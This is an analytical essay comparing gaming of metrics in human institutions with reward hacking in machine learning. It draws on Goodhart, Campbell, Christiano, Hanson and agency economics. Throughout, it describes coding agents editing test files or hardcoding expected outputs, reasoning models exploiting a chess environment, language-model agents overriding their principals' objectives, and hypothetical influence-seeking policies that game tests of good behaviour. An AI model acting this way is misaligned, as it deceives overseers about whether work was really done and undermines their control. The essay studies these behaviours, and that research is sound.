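# Do gaming rates in human institutions predict how often machine learning systems game their rewards?

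## What a gaming rate measures, in institutions and in learning systems

Gaming means raising a score in a way that its designer did not intend and that does nothing for the goal behind the score. Social scientists have documented it for decades in schools, police forces, factories and hospitals. It also occurs in machine learning, where engineers train a system on a numerical reward and the system sometimes earns a high reward without doing the job. Some of the research on institutions gives gaming rates as percentages. Whether these can predict how often machines game their rewards depends first on what they measure.

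A school district wants its pupils to learn. Learning is hard to observe, so the district sets a standardised test and ties teachers' pay or jobs to the results. A software company wants programs that work, so it gives a task to a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs code by itself, and then runs automated tests that feed the program fixed inputs and check its outputs. During training, the agent earns a reward when every test passes. The pupils' test results and the program's passed tests are both proxies, measurable scores that stand in for a goal nobody can measure directly. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) also uses the school example, in which people want to know which teachers are effective and so measure their pupils' test scores.

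The teacher can raise her proxy by teaching better, but she can also drill the class on questions she expects to come up or change wrong answers on the pupils' answer sheets. The agent can write a correct program, or it can write one that checks for the tests' inputs and prints the expected answers. It can also edit the test files so that they always report success. Each of these shortcuts is an exploit. Researchers call exploits by machine learning systems reward hacking, which Thomas and Uminsky describe as an algorithm learning a "clever" way to optimise its reward function that subverts the designer's intent.

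The two cases are closer than they may look. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the social psychologist Donald Campbell describes an American experiment in Texarkana, where outside contractors gave extra teaching to undereducated children and the schools paid them by each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test, much as a program might print a test's expected outputs instead of computing them. They argued that the contract defined the goal as better scores on that one test. Most observers thought this scandalous, but Campbell adds that people were still debating whether contractors could tutor pupils on similar items from other tests. Any gaming rate therefore depends on what the investigator counts as gaming. An investigator who counts drilling will find more gaming than one who counts only forged answer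 sheets, even in the same schools and the same year.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law came out of a failure in Charles Goodhart's own work as an economist at the Bank of England. Around 1970 he and a colleague estimated how much money people and firms would hold at given incomes and interest rates, and the relationship looked stable. The Bank used this as one argument for dropping direct limits on bank lending in 1971 and relying on interest rates. Within a couple of years the relationship broke down for the broad measure of money, which the Bank had preferred, but held for the narrow measure. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that across most developed countries, the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for whichever definition of money the central bank had picked as its indicator. He turned the observation into a joking footnote for a conference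 in Australia in 1975. In the version that Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) reproduce in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, any pattern that people have found in statistics "will tend to collapse" when somebody leans on it as a means of control.

Nobody in that story cheated. By Goodhart's own account, the banks, free to compete, offered much better interest on deposits, and the old pattern of money holding disappeared along with the old rates. His law is therefore wider than gaming and covers any case where using a regularity for control changes the behaviour that produced it. The commonly quoted version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later rewording that Thomas and Uminsky credit to Strathern (1997).

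Campbell's law is closer to the teacher's situation. He wrote that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the harder people will press to falsify it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to track. He compared votes with census counts in Chicago. Voting had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, yet people trusted the census more. He thought they were right to, because votes decided jobs, money and power, while the census had decided very little until shortly before he wrote.

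Campbell described his evidence as mostly anecdotal, and neither law contains a number. The phrases "will tend to" and "the more" give only the direction of the effect. A reader who accepts both laws still cannot tell whether to expect gaming from one teacher in a hundred or from half of them, and has even less basis for predicting how often the coding agent will game its reward.

### Why people try so few exploits

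In his Nobel lecture, the economist Herbert Simon (1978) gave an account of human choice that explains where proxies such as test scores come from and why people explore so few ways of beating them. In the 1930s he studied how Milwaukee ran its playgrounds. The school board and the public works department agreed on the programme's aims but quarrelled constantly over money, with one side favouring play supervision and the other physical upkeep. Economics textbooks told them to balance the marginal return on each, but nobody had any way to measure those returns. Simon concluded that when an organisation cannot connect its actions to its goals, it judges its decisions against lesser goals that it can connect to them, and that these depend on who is deciding and sometimes on that person's self-interest.

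The same limits apply to the person judged by the proxy. Classical models of rational choice assume that people know every available option, can work out the consequences of each and can compare them all on one scale. Real people have to search for options. One revised model, which Simon credits to the economist George Stigler and had also worked out himself, has people search until the expected gain from searching further is no longer worth the effort. Simon objects that people would then have to estimate that gain and effort in a situation already too complicated for them. He proposed a simpler process, in which people form an idea of how good an option they ought to find, an aspiration level, and take the first option that meets it. He called this satisficing.

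Suppose the teacher needs her class average to reach a certain mark. She tries practice papers, the average rises enough, and she stops. She never learns whether the marking software has a flaw, or whether sending the weakest pupils on a trip on test day would have raised the average further, because she has no reason to look. Over a career she may try a handful of approaches. A satisficing teacher may still cheat, since the first good-enough option she finds could be changing pupils' answers. Her aspiration can also shift, since Simon held that aspirations rise where good options are plentiful and fall where they are scarce.

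People also hold back on purpose. Thomas and Uminsky repeat a maxim about Soviet production targets, that a wise director fulfils the plan by 105 per cent but never by 125. A large overshoot invites a higher target the next year. Such a director may know how to get a bigger number and choose not to.

### How a reward becomes a policy

A learning system comes to its exploits by another route. What training produces is a policy, the rule by which the system chooses what to do in each situation. In a coding agent the policy is a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Reinforcement learning starts from an existing policy and repeats a short cycle:

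1. The agent attempts a task many times. It draws each step at random according to the policy's probabilities, so the attempts differ.
2. The tests score each attempt, say 1 if everything passes and 0 if anything fails.
3. An algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the attempts with high scores become more probable and those with low scores less so.
4. The cycle begins again, on this task or others, with the adjusted policy.

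The textbook form of the third step is

change in θ = α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(attempt)

Here θ stands for the parameters, and π(attempt) is the probability the policy gave to that attempt. ∇ marks the direction in which the parameters must move to make the attempt more likely. R is the reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward over all attempts, and α sets the size of the step. An attempt becomes more likely if its reward beat the baseline and less likely if it fell short, regardless of how it earned that reward.

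Suppose, as an invented example, that honest attempts at a set of hard tasks pass 30 per cent of the time, while one attempt in a hundred prints the expected answers and always passes. Out of 1,000 attempts, the 990 honest ones produce 297 passes and the 10 exploits produce 10, so exploits make up 1 per cent of the attempts but 3.3 per cent of the passes. Crude training that taught the agent only to reproduce its passing attempts would raise the exploit's share of attempts to 3.3 per cent in the next round and about 10 per cent in the one after, provided honest attempts did not pass more often in the meantime. They usually do, which slows the shift. If none of the 1,000 attempts had contained the exploit, this training could not have reinforced it.

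Thomas and Uminsky write that in deep learning the measure is the target by definition, since training a network means finding parameters that improve a number. A school test has stakes only if somebody decides to attach them, whereas the coding agent's tests have stakes from the first update, and any behavior that passes them affects the policy, whether or not it was intended. Thomas and Uminsky mention a rebuilt version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, that learned to pass its turn forever if its training rules allowed it.

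### How often, and how completely

The word "rate" tends to conflate two quantities, and the argument about people and machines depends on both. Frequency is the share of a stated set of cases in which gaming occurs. Completeness is how far the score replaces the goal once an agent games, from a slight distortion to a score that reflects no progress toward the goal.

A gaming frequency means little without a stated unit. In schools, the unit could be teachers, classrooms or test sittings, and for the coding agent it could be attempts, tasks or whole training runs. If an agent games one attempt in fifty on every task, its frequency is 2 per cent by attempts and 100 per cent by tasks.

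Even among people, gaming varies widely in how completely it separates the score from the goal. Campbell describes Soviet factories that were judged by the total weight of their output and so made only their heaviest product. A nail factory made the largest nails, which were real but of a size few people needed. Thomas and Uminsky describe the American bank Wells Fargo, which rewarded staff for selling extra products to existing customers. Employees opened accounts without the customers' consent, which raised the score without any sale. Among machines, TDWI (2026), a trade site for data professionals, retells the case of a simulated racing boat that learned to drive in circles collecting bonuses and did not finish the race.

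Hennessy and Goodhart's model shows how high frequency and low completeness can go together. Suppose a lender scores applicants with a published formula. An applicant can inflate some figure in the application by an amount *a*, at a cost of *ca*²/2, where *c* sets how costly faking is. If the formula gives that figure a weight β, the applicant gains β*a* and does best by choosing *a* = β/*c*. Every applicant inflates, so the frequency of gaming is 100 per cent. But if *c* is the same for everyone, they all inflate by the same amount and waste their effort, because the lender can subtract a constant from every score and predict as well as before. Conversely, if one school in an otherwise honest district forges every answer sheet, the frequency is low but completeness is high, because that school's scores no longer carry any information about its pupils.

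John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, propose a single mechanism for what they call proxy failure in schools, economics, machine learning and ecology. They note that the failure is often partial. A proxy can still serve its goal under moderate pressure to optimise it and fail under stronger pressure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define the problem as using a metric so heavily that optimising it further is useless or harmful.

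### Four factors behind a frequency

A measured frequency is roughly the product of four things: opportunity, discovery, willingness and detection.

The split is a bookkeeping device introduced here to sort the evidence, and none of the works named above uses it.

Opportunity is the share of cases in which an exploit exists. If an outside examiner brings sealed papers and takes them away afterward, the teacher cannot change the students' answers. If the company keeps the tests on a separate machine, the agent cannot edit them, though it may still pass by luck or by guessing their inputs.

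Discovery is the probability that an agent finds an exploit where one exists. The teacher finds one by thinking of it or hearing about it from a colleague. The coding agent finds one when random sampling produces it or when earlier training has made such a trick likely.

Willingness is the probability that an agent uses an exploit it has found. For a machine, the word refers only to how often the agent uses the exploit, not to any motive. Finding and using are hard to separate during training, because the agent usually finds an exploit by carrying it out. Each later update can then change how often the behaviour recurs.

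Detection is the probability that the investigator counts an act of gaming that took place. Campbell cites police departments that raised their reported share of solved crimes by not recording some complaints. This is hard to detect because no independent record of the complaints exists. In Texarkana, it took an outside evaluator to uncover the teaching of test answers. A company can store every program its agent writes and run each one on fresh inputs, which easily catches programs that just print the expected answers but catches subtler exploits less reliably.

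The supposed differences between people and machines affect different factors. If machines search more widely than a satisficing teacher does, discovery goes up. If people hold back because dishonesty would bring guilt or harm their self-image or reputation (their lying cost), and a machine has no such cost, the difference lies in willingness. The lying cost *c* can also govern completeness, because the inflation in Hennessy and Goodhart's formula, β/*c*, grows without limit as *c* approaches zero. Sustained training pressure affects discovery through the number of attempts and willingness through the updates, but its largest supposed effect is on completeness, which none of the four factors captures.

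The opportunity to game a measure and the chance of being caught depend mostly on the setting and the investigator. A badly guarded test will raise the measured gaming rate for both teachers and coding agents, and a careless audit will lower it for both. Measured rates for people and machines can therefore differ widely even if both would behave identically under the same conditions.

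## The view that institutional evidence understates machine gaming

One answer is that a learning system will game its score more than people would, even in the same setting and under the same audit. If so, a gaming rate measured in schools or hospitals is a lower bound for machines, and perhaps a very low one. The main sources for this view are theoretical and do not compare rates, so the argument has to be pieced together.

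### Christiano on goals that are easy to measure

The best-known version comes from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). He begins with someone who wants a voter called Bob to vote for Alice. She can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or build a model of his behaviour and search for actions that lead to the vote. But she cannot learn by trial and error how to help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, because she gets no quick feedback on whether she has succeeded. Christiano draws similar contrasts elsewhere, such as between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime.

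In each pair, the measurable goal is already easier to pursue. He argues that machine learning will widen the gap because it lets people try "a huge number of possible strategies". He expects societies to respond by building proxies for what they care about, and the proxies to diverge from those goals. For example, he expects law enforcement to reduce complaints and increase people's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints.

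Campbell's police departments were already leaving complaints unrecorded half a century ago, and Christiano does not claim that such behaviour is new. He writes that machine learning will amplify forces that already favour measurable goals, and that in the short term the result will not look very different from corporate lobbying or the usual problems of employing agents whose interests differ from one's own. On his account, institutional experience therefore describes the early stage fairly well but is misleading when extrapolated to systems that search much harder. The economist Robin Hanson disputes this in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, arguing that economic models already assume perfectly rational agents and typically find modest losses.

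The second half of Christiano's essay describes a more deliberate kind of gaming. Training might produce a policy that seeks influence, and such a policy would perform well in training because that is a good way to gain influence. Christiano expects it to be "aggressively gaming whatever standard you applied", including any test of whether it seems well behaved. He says he does not know how often training would come across such policies. He is somewhat reassured that training changes successful policies gradually, so a system might settle into roughly the right behaviour before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from this strategy. If such a policy did emerge, investigators would record very little gaming, because the system would look harmless for as long as that helped it gain influence.

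Thomas and Uminsky raise a similar concern, based on everyday uses of metrics. They write that optimising metrics is neither new nor unique to AI, but that AI can be "even too efficient" at it. In one of their examples, Google treated hours of YouTube viewing as a sign that viewers were happy with what they found. According to Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, this favoured conspiracy theories because people who believe that the rest of the media is lying watch more YouTube, though presumably nobody at Google set out to promote that belief.

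Much of their evidence, however, concerns people gaming algorithms, with fake clicks, fake reviews and essays padded with sophisticated words for automatic graders. They say they are mainly interested in systems that mix human and algorithmic behaviour. Their paper supports the claim that machine learning makes the consequences of a bad metric more serious, but it gives much less support to the claim that a machine will game a given metric more often than a person would.

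### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms by which proxies fail, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. How a wider search could break a proxy depends on which mechanism applies, and only some of them involve gaming.

Regressional failure comes from random error in the proxy. Suppose a teacher's score is the sum of her real effect on learning and luck, and that the two are independent, follow bell curves around zero and vary equally from teacher to teacher. Teachers who score 20 points above average are then, on average, only 10 points better than average, because luck accounts for the other half. A district that keeps only its top scorers will overestimate them even though nobody has gamed the score, but it will still end up with better teachers than it had before. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the simplest of the four effects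 and the only one that no choice of measure can avoid.

Extremal failure occurs when selection pushes the proxy into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Their example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it can handle, so its readings stop tracking damage in the strongest storms. A relationship can also fail because someone fitted too simple a formula to ordinary cases. Suppose, as an invented example, that a class working through p practice papers gains p points on the test but only p − p²/40 points of real learning. At five papers the class has gained 5 points on the test and about 4.4 points of learning, so the test looks like a good proxy. Learning peaks at 10 points after 20 papers. At 40 papers the score has risen by 40 points and the learning gain has fallen back to zero. A teacher who always stops at five papers would not collect the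 data that shows this decline.

In the causal variant, the person using the metric changes the system that produced the correlation. A planner can use wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, but if she builds enough of them in one place, they slow the wind and her measurements no longer apply. Teaching pupils general test-taking skills weakens the link between their scores on two tests that used to agree. The crudest case is manipulating the metric directly, as when a teacher changes the grades, which raises M without changing G.

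Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own goals. Campbell's law falls in this category because it concerns people who know which measure a decision rests on and act on that measure before the decision is made. So does the "cobra effect", named after a supposed episode in colonial India in which the British paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect the money. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the incentive as adding the regulator's metric to the agent's original goal.

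That formula also helps compare people and machines, although the paper does not use it this way. A teacher's original goal may include pride in her work, affection for her pupils and a dislike of lying, so a bonus for test scores adds one more term to a sum that already has many. In a coding agent, the original goal corresponds to whatever dispositions earlier training left. Reinforcement learning then adds the metric again with every update, and nothing in the basic procedure preserves the other terms. The view that machines game more amounts to a claim that the metric will come to outweigh the other terms.

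### What weak optimisation can hide

People who hold this view distrust institutional evidence mainly because of extremal failure. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant point out that weak optimisation may show no sign of a breakdown that strong optimisation later causes. Regressional failure grows smoothly with optimisation pressure, so a careful observer can see it coming, but extremal failure can involve a sharp change in behaviour as a system scales up, which makes it harder to anticipate. On this argument, a long record of modest gaming among people is weak evidence of what happens under more pressure.

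Suppose one strategy in 100,000 earns the maximum score without serving the goal. A teacher who tries 20 strategies at random has a 0.02 per cent chance of finding it. A machine learning system that makes a million attempts will almost certainly find it, and will find it ten times on average. A study of one teacher, or of fifty, would probably report that no exploit exists. But institutions contain many people who can share what they find. A thousand teachers trying 20 strategies each make 20,000 attempts, which gives an 18 per cent chance that at least one finds the exploit and can pass it on. Machine search therefore has a smaller advantage over a whole profession than over a single teacher.

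Evidence from machines may also understate gaming. The results in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) were not expected to capture adversarial failure, because the models studied were not powerful enough to manipulate the proxy. The paper warns that its results might break down for models that are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites reasoning models that exploited flaws in a chess environment after inferring that they could not beat a strong opponent legally.

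Maier and colleagues also give the most formal statement of the case, drawing on El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024). *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* proves that the outcome of heavy optimisation depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how likely very large gaps are. If large gaps are rare enough compared with large values of the goal, pushing the score higher keeps helping. With heavier tails, further pushing becomes useless (the weak form of Goodhart's law) or harmful (the strong form), because the highest scores come mostly from cases where the gap is very large.

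Nobody can write the true goal down as a formula, so nobody can check in advance which regime applies. Maier and colleagues think the harmful regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since the gap can grow along any dimension that the proxy leaves out. They conclude that developers need to limit optimisation. These claims go beyond the proofs, which cover only particular families of distributions, and not knowing a tail's shape is not evidence that it is heavy. The mathematics also applies equally to people and machines. A school system that selected hard enough on test scores would face the same three possibilities, so the results support the view that institutional evidence understates machine gaming only if training optimises harder than institutions do.

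### Three premises and two conclusions

Put together, the argument has three premises:

1. A learning system searches through more strategies than a person does.
2. A learning system pays no personal cost for cheating.
3. Training goes on pushing the score upward past the point where a person would stop.

It draws two conclusions, that machines will game more frequently than people and that their gaming will be more complete.

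Christiano argues for the premises about wider search and sustained pressure, but his essay does not discuss the personal downsides of cheating. The premise about those downsides comes from research on human dishonesty and serves to explain why human gaming rates are as low as they are.

Either of the first two premises would be enough, if nothing else changed, to support the conclusion that machines game their rewards more often than institutional evidence suggests. A wider search finds more exploits, and a system that faces no personal consequences is more likely to use them. Sustained pressure also makes gaming more frequent, because each update reinforces any exploit that earned a reward.

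The argument that machines game more completely than people rests mainly on sustained pressure. A person who has inflated a score enough to keep her job has little reason to go on, whereas training continues as long as a higher score remains available and engineers keep it running. But updates cannot reinforce an exploit that the policy has never tried, so the argument also depends partly on wider search. The absence of a personal cost matters too, since faking increases as its cost falls in Hennessy and Goodhart's model.

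A wider search leads to more gaming only if a high score is easier to reach by exploit than by honest work, because the search also turns up better honest solutions. Christiano gives a reason to expect exploits to be easier, in a passage that the researcher Carl Shulman quotes in the comments under *What failure looks like*. An AI judged by what its sensors show can either improve the world or control what reaches the sensors, and far fewer constraints apply to the second. The coding agent has a similar choice. A program that really works must be right on every input, while an edited test file needs only to report success. On easy tasks honest work may still be the shorter route, and a wider search would then favour it.

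### What the argument takes for granted

The conclusion about frequency also depends on what limits human gaming. Suppose investigators find gaming in 4 per cent of classrooms and miss none of it. Every classroom might offer an exploit, with a fifth of teachers finding it and a fifth of those using it. A machine that always found and used exploits would then game in 100 per cent of cases, 25 times the human rate. Alternatively, only 5 per cent of classrooms might offer an exploit, with about nine in ten teachers there finding it and nine in ten of those using it. The same machine would then game in 5 per cent of cases.

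A defender of this view can reply that some exploit nearly always exists, and that people who seem to have no opportunity to game a system have just failed to find one. Sealed exam papers, for example, stop a teacher who considers only the ordinary ways of seeing them early. Complicated software may well nearly always contain some exploit. But the argument then depends on exploits that nobody has found yet, and we cannot tell from a human gaming rate how many of those there are.

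Willingness to cheat raises a similar problem. Teachers who know how to cheat may refrain because they would feel guilty or because they might be fired. Only guilt and similar feelings count as internal restraints. If people refrain mainly because they fear punishment, engineers can imitate punishment by giving a low reward to every exploit they catch, and machines would be missing much less of what restrains people. The argument therefore depends on people being honest even when they could cheat safely.

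This view also assumes that proxies stay roughly as they are. But an institution can rewrite its test after a scandal, and a company can repair its tests after each training run. A machine's wider search might even help the company by exposing weak points faster than human staff would. Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics at once, because people find it harder to game many than one. They cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses. They also mention a proposal to make a weighted random choice among options instead of searching for the highest-scoring one, which lowers performance somewhat. Using several metrics only partly carries over to machines. Engineers can run many checks on a coding agent, but ordinary reinforcement learning combines them into a single reward for each attempt, so the agent only needs to raise that reward.

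Christiano agrees that people will recognise bad proxies, improve them and add restrictions, and that this will work "for a while". As the systems become more complex, he expects the repairs to become too hard for unaided human reasoning. People will then have to find the repairs by trial and error too, judging them by some other measurable score that has the same problem.

Christiano, who wrote the best-known version of the argument, is less pessimistic about the most complete kind of gaming. Shulman asked him in the comments whether a system trained to produce videos that people approve of would simply take over the camera. Christiano answered that most plausible routes to corrupting a sensor pass through intermediate stages with hints of corruption. A weaker AI could recognise those hints, so the behaviour would earn a low reward before it developed. He expects this safeguard to break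 down eventually, but "quite late". He also said that in his median outcome people avoid the catastrophe.

### What would count against each premise

The premise about search would be weaker if more capable systems gamed tasks with a known exploit no more often than less capable ones. It would also be weaker if large groups of people, given time and a reason to share tricks, found the same exploits as the machines, or if training explored less than the number of attempts suggests. A million attempts drawn from a policy that gives almost no probability to unusual behaviour may contain only a few distinct strategies.

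Two observations would undermine the premise that people have a restraint against gaming that machines lack. The first would be if systems declined to use exploits they had demonstrably found, about as often as people do, without any penalty in training. That would suggest that earlier training on human writing had given them something like a scruple. The second would be if people cheated nearly as much as they could whenever they were sure of not being caught, since they would then have little restraint themselves.

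The clearest evidence against the argument from sustained pressure would be a goal that kept improving, or at least levelled off, while training pushed the proxy far beyond its normal range. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's terms, this would suggest that the gap between the proxy and the goal does not have a long tail. Evidence that institutions had, after decades of pressure, reached scores that reflected no real achievement would also weaken the contrast between institutions and machines.

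This last premise is the hardest to refute. If weak optimisation can hide a breakdown, as Demski and Garrabrant argue, then good results at today's level of pressure do not rule out failure at a higher one, and a defender can always say that the test stopped too soon. The argument can be tested only if its defenders say in advance how much pressure they expect a given proxy to withstand. Maier and colleagues hold that nobody can know this beforehand. They may be right, but their position also means that no number of good results would count against it.

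## The view that institutional experience is a fair guide

Economists have spent decades studying the losses people incur when they delegate work to others who know more about it. Robin Hanson draws on this research to argue that clever machines should cause losses of a familiar and modest size. John and colleagues argue instead from a single mechanism they propose for proxy failure. The two arguments are independent, and neither was meant to predict a gaming rate.

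### What it costs to use a clever agent

In economics, a principal pays an agent to act for her. The agent can sometimes earn an agency rent, an extra payment it gets because the principal cannot see everything it knows and does. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson distinguishes this from agency failure, in which the principal gets less of what she wanted even if the agent gets nothing extra.

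A textbook model shows where the rent comes from. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company hires a contractor to repair a fault that costs it 50. If he works, which costs him 10 in effort, the fault disappears 80 per cent of the time. If he idles, it goes away by itself 30 per cent of the time. A company that could watch him would pay him 10 for working and come out 0.8 × 50 − 10 = 30 ahead on average. But it sees only whether the fault is gone, so it offers a bonus *w* for success. He works only if

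0.8*w* − 10 ≥ 0.3*w*

which means that *w* must be at least 20. He then earns 16 on average for work that cost him 10. The extra 6 is his rent, and the company ends up 24 ahead instead of 30.

The contractor in this model is already perfectly rational. He knows his odds exactly and picks whatever pays best, so a cleverer contractor would make the same choice and the company would still lose 6. This illustrates Hanson's objection to Christiano that even models with perfectly rational agents find only modest losses. Hanson knows of no result showing that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. He says agency problems get worse when agents can hide more of what they know and do, outcomes are noisy, the parties are impatient or averse to risk, an agent is hard to replace, principals can threaten more extreme outcomes, or agents can coordinate with one another.

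That list does not include intelligence, but intelligence could affect the items on it. A coding agent that writes more code in an hour than its reviewers can read in a week has more hidden actions than a human contractor, whatever its reasoning ability. More capable machines may therefore not meet the condition "other things being equal".

Hanson also expects losses to agents to grow roughly in proportion to the activity, so people who do twice as much and get twice the value lose about twice as much. In the example, two faults would cost the company 12 in rent and leave it 48 ahead. Christiano's argument, as Hanson reads it, depends on losses outgrowing gains until people are worse off than before. Hanson thinks anyone who says machines will break the usual pattern so badly must argue for it, and he mentions the 234,000 papers that Google Scholar then listed under "principal-agent". He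 cites no result for the proportional growth, which he calls easy to believe.

Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs agents to help run the kingdom. He finds it far from obvious that the child would do worse on average by choosing a more capable agent, or if all the available agents became more capable, and he suspects the child would do better.

The mathematician Stuart Armstrong answered this with examples of real child monarchs in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his protector, Richard III. The Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor under house arrest. In Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, the ten-year-old Athitayawong reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him. Armstrong argues that economists study settings where strong institutions punish the worst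 abuses, and that Hanson's conclusion holds only where institutions or rivals can restrain the agent.

A commenter objected that Armstrong had chosen his cases selectively. Advisers depose adult rulers too, so what matters is whether they depose children at a higher rate. If they do not, the gap in ability between ruler and adviser may matter less than Armstrong suggests. This is the right kind of comparison for studying gaming rates because it measures how often betrayal happens as the agent's advantage grows, but neither Hanson nor Armstrong supplies the figures.

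### Actions the principal does not know about

In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the economics of agency to see what it implies about AI. They first asked Christiano whether his scenario required unusually large rents, and he said it did not. On his account, AI systems collect ordinary rents, and the main harm comes later, when they have used those rents to gain influence over the future. Economists who study agency estimate how much an agent can extract but say little about what it does with the gains. Carlier and Davidson concede that Hanson's reading was reasonable, given how Christiano had worded parts of his essay.

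Their main objection is that most of these models assume the principal knows everything the agent could do, even if she cannot see which action it chooses. The company above knows that its contractor will either work or idle. If he can also alter the monitoring software so that the fault no longer shows, he can always earn the bonus of 20 without effort, while honest work leaves him 6 after his effort. He will alter the software every time, and the company will pay 20 and get no work. Had the company known of this option, it would never have tied the bonus to that software. The modest loss of 6 therefore depended on the assumption that the company knew all the contractor's options.

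This assumption leaves out most of the problem of reward hacking, because engineers are usually caught out by exploits they had not thought of. Carlier and Davidson raised a similar case with the economist Daniel Garrett, who agreed that the usual models don't cover principals who are unaware of catastrophic actions. They conclude that the modest rents in those models show only that economists have taken little interest in such cases.

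A few economists do model unawareness. In one paper, an employer does not know that a worker can raise short-run performance at the expense of later profits. Predictably, the worker gains by doing so and the employer loses. Carlier and Davidson doubt that more models of this kind would help, because it is uncertain whether the principal has overlooked something, and the modeller has to decide that in advance.

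They also looked for models in which the principal is less rational than the agent, as people might be when dealing with very capable machines. After a long search and asking several contract theorists, they found two papers. Economists more often study the reverse case, in which a sophisticated firm exploits an individual's mistakes.

Their last major complaint is that results change sharply with the assumptions. The contractor example shows this too. If the company can fine him 6 for a failure and pay 14 for a success, he still has just enough reason to work, but he earns 10 on average and no rent. With no fines the company loses 6, and with an unknown exploit it loses 20 and gets nothing. Carlier and Davidson conclude that nobody can say in general how large an AI system's rents would be. Harder tasks and weaker monitoring would increase them. Competition might reduce them, since a developer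 can copy an AI system far more easily than a society can train another skilled worker.

### Hanson's answers and the missing models

Hanson replied that Carlier and Davidson had misdescribed him. He said he had claimed only that the burden of argument lay with those who thought AI radically different, not that the economic research was strong evidence against Christiano. He added that people have complained thousands of times about theories resting on unproven assumptions, and that this complaint would count equally against theory in any field. On unawareness, he pointed out that real employers must often overlook things their staff can do. He argued that if models that ignored this failed to explain a large share of real agency problems, economists would have had every reason to include it. He also saw no harm in a model whose conclusions follow directly from its assumptions, since supply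 and demand is such a model.

Hanson's best point is about real employers, but it rests on experience rather than models. Companies do get by although their staff know tricks that managers have never heard of. This is evidence about employees, who accept results that are good enough, have careers to lose and try only a few tricks. Hanson's argument from perfectly rational agents was supposed to settle whether it extends to a system that tries many more.

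Wei Dai asked for a concrete model in which imperfect monitoring alone creates a rent, because he expected competing agents to bid the rent away. After his question, Carlier and Davidson changed their claim that agents will get some rents to say that they could. In the contractor example, competition does not remove the rent, because a rival who accepted a smaller bonus would have no reason to do the work. But the rent also depends on a rule against fines, so imperfect monitoring alone does not create it.

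The other request went to Hanson, who had said that economists do have models with a limited principal and a perfectly rational agent, and that these show no huge added rents. When a commenter asked which models he meant, Hanson linked to a search for "principal agent" and, when pressed, sent another search and three papers. The commenter reported that in all three the principal was either perfectly rational or exactly as limited as the agent. Together with Carlier and Davidson's two papers, this leaves very little theory about the case that matters most here, in which the agent knows of exploits that the principal does not.

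A comment under *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* describes a study by Phelps and Ranson (2023) in which systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 acted as agents for a principal in a simple online shopping task. Both overrode the principal's objectives. GPT-3.5 changed its behaviour more when the experimenters varied who knew what, while the more capable GPT-4 kept more rigidly to the dispositions it had from training. Two models that are now several generations old cannot establish a trend, but the result does not fit the view that more capable agents simply get better at exploiting hidden information.

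### Losses are not frequencies

Even if Hanson is right about the size of losses, gaming could still be common. In the contractor example, the company gives up a fifth of what it could have had even though the contractor never idles, because it pays him a rent to keep him honest. In Hennessy and Goodhart's lending model, every applicant games the formula, yet the lender may lose nothing.

The same gap affects an observation that Carlier and Davidson credit to the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Since the industrial revolution, societies seem to have used more and more proxies and optimised them harder, and life has kept getting better. Garfinkel thought this was evidence against the part of Christiano's scenario in which proxies slowly diverge from what people want. It is good evidence against a simple version of that worry, since exam grades, sales targets and profit figures have multiplied without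 ruining the societies that use them. But it concerns only the net result, and life could improve because of medicine and cheap energy while gaming became more common in every school. It also cannot show what would happen at a level of optimisation that no society has yet reached.

### The Hanoi rat bounty

John and colleagues begin with a case in which people gamed a proxy. In the spring of 1902, French colonial officials in Hanoi, afraid of bubonic plague, began paying rat catchers for each dead rat. The number of corpses grew exponentially over the next few months, but the rats underground seemed as numerous as ever. When the heaps of corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid for tails instead and opened the scheme to everyone at one cent a tail. Residents were soon delivering thousands of tails, and tailless rats were running about the city, perhaps because people had let them go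 to breed. Some residents farmed rats. When the officials ended the programme, the breeders released their now worthless rats, and the rat population surged.

The goal was fewer rats, and the proxy was first corpses and then tails. The usual exploit only fails to serve the goal, but farming rats worked against it. The story doesn't give the share of tails that came from farmed rats, so it shows how gaming can happen but not how often.

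John and colleagues use the Hanoi case to introduce their mechanism. A regulator, such as a government, a market or a part of the brain, rewards or selects agents by a proxy for a goal. They argue that this creates pressure that pulls the proxy away from the goal under two conditions. First, the reward must have consequences for the agents, and higher stakes mean more pressure. Second, the system must be complex enough that some ways of raising the proxy serve the goal less well than others. Hanoi met both conditions, because people wanted the cents and could get tails by farming rats. The company with the coding agent also meets them if the agent can edit the test files.

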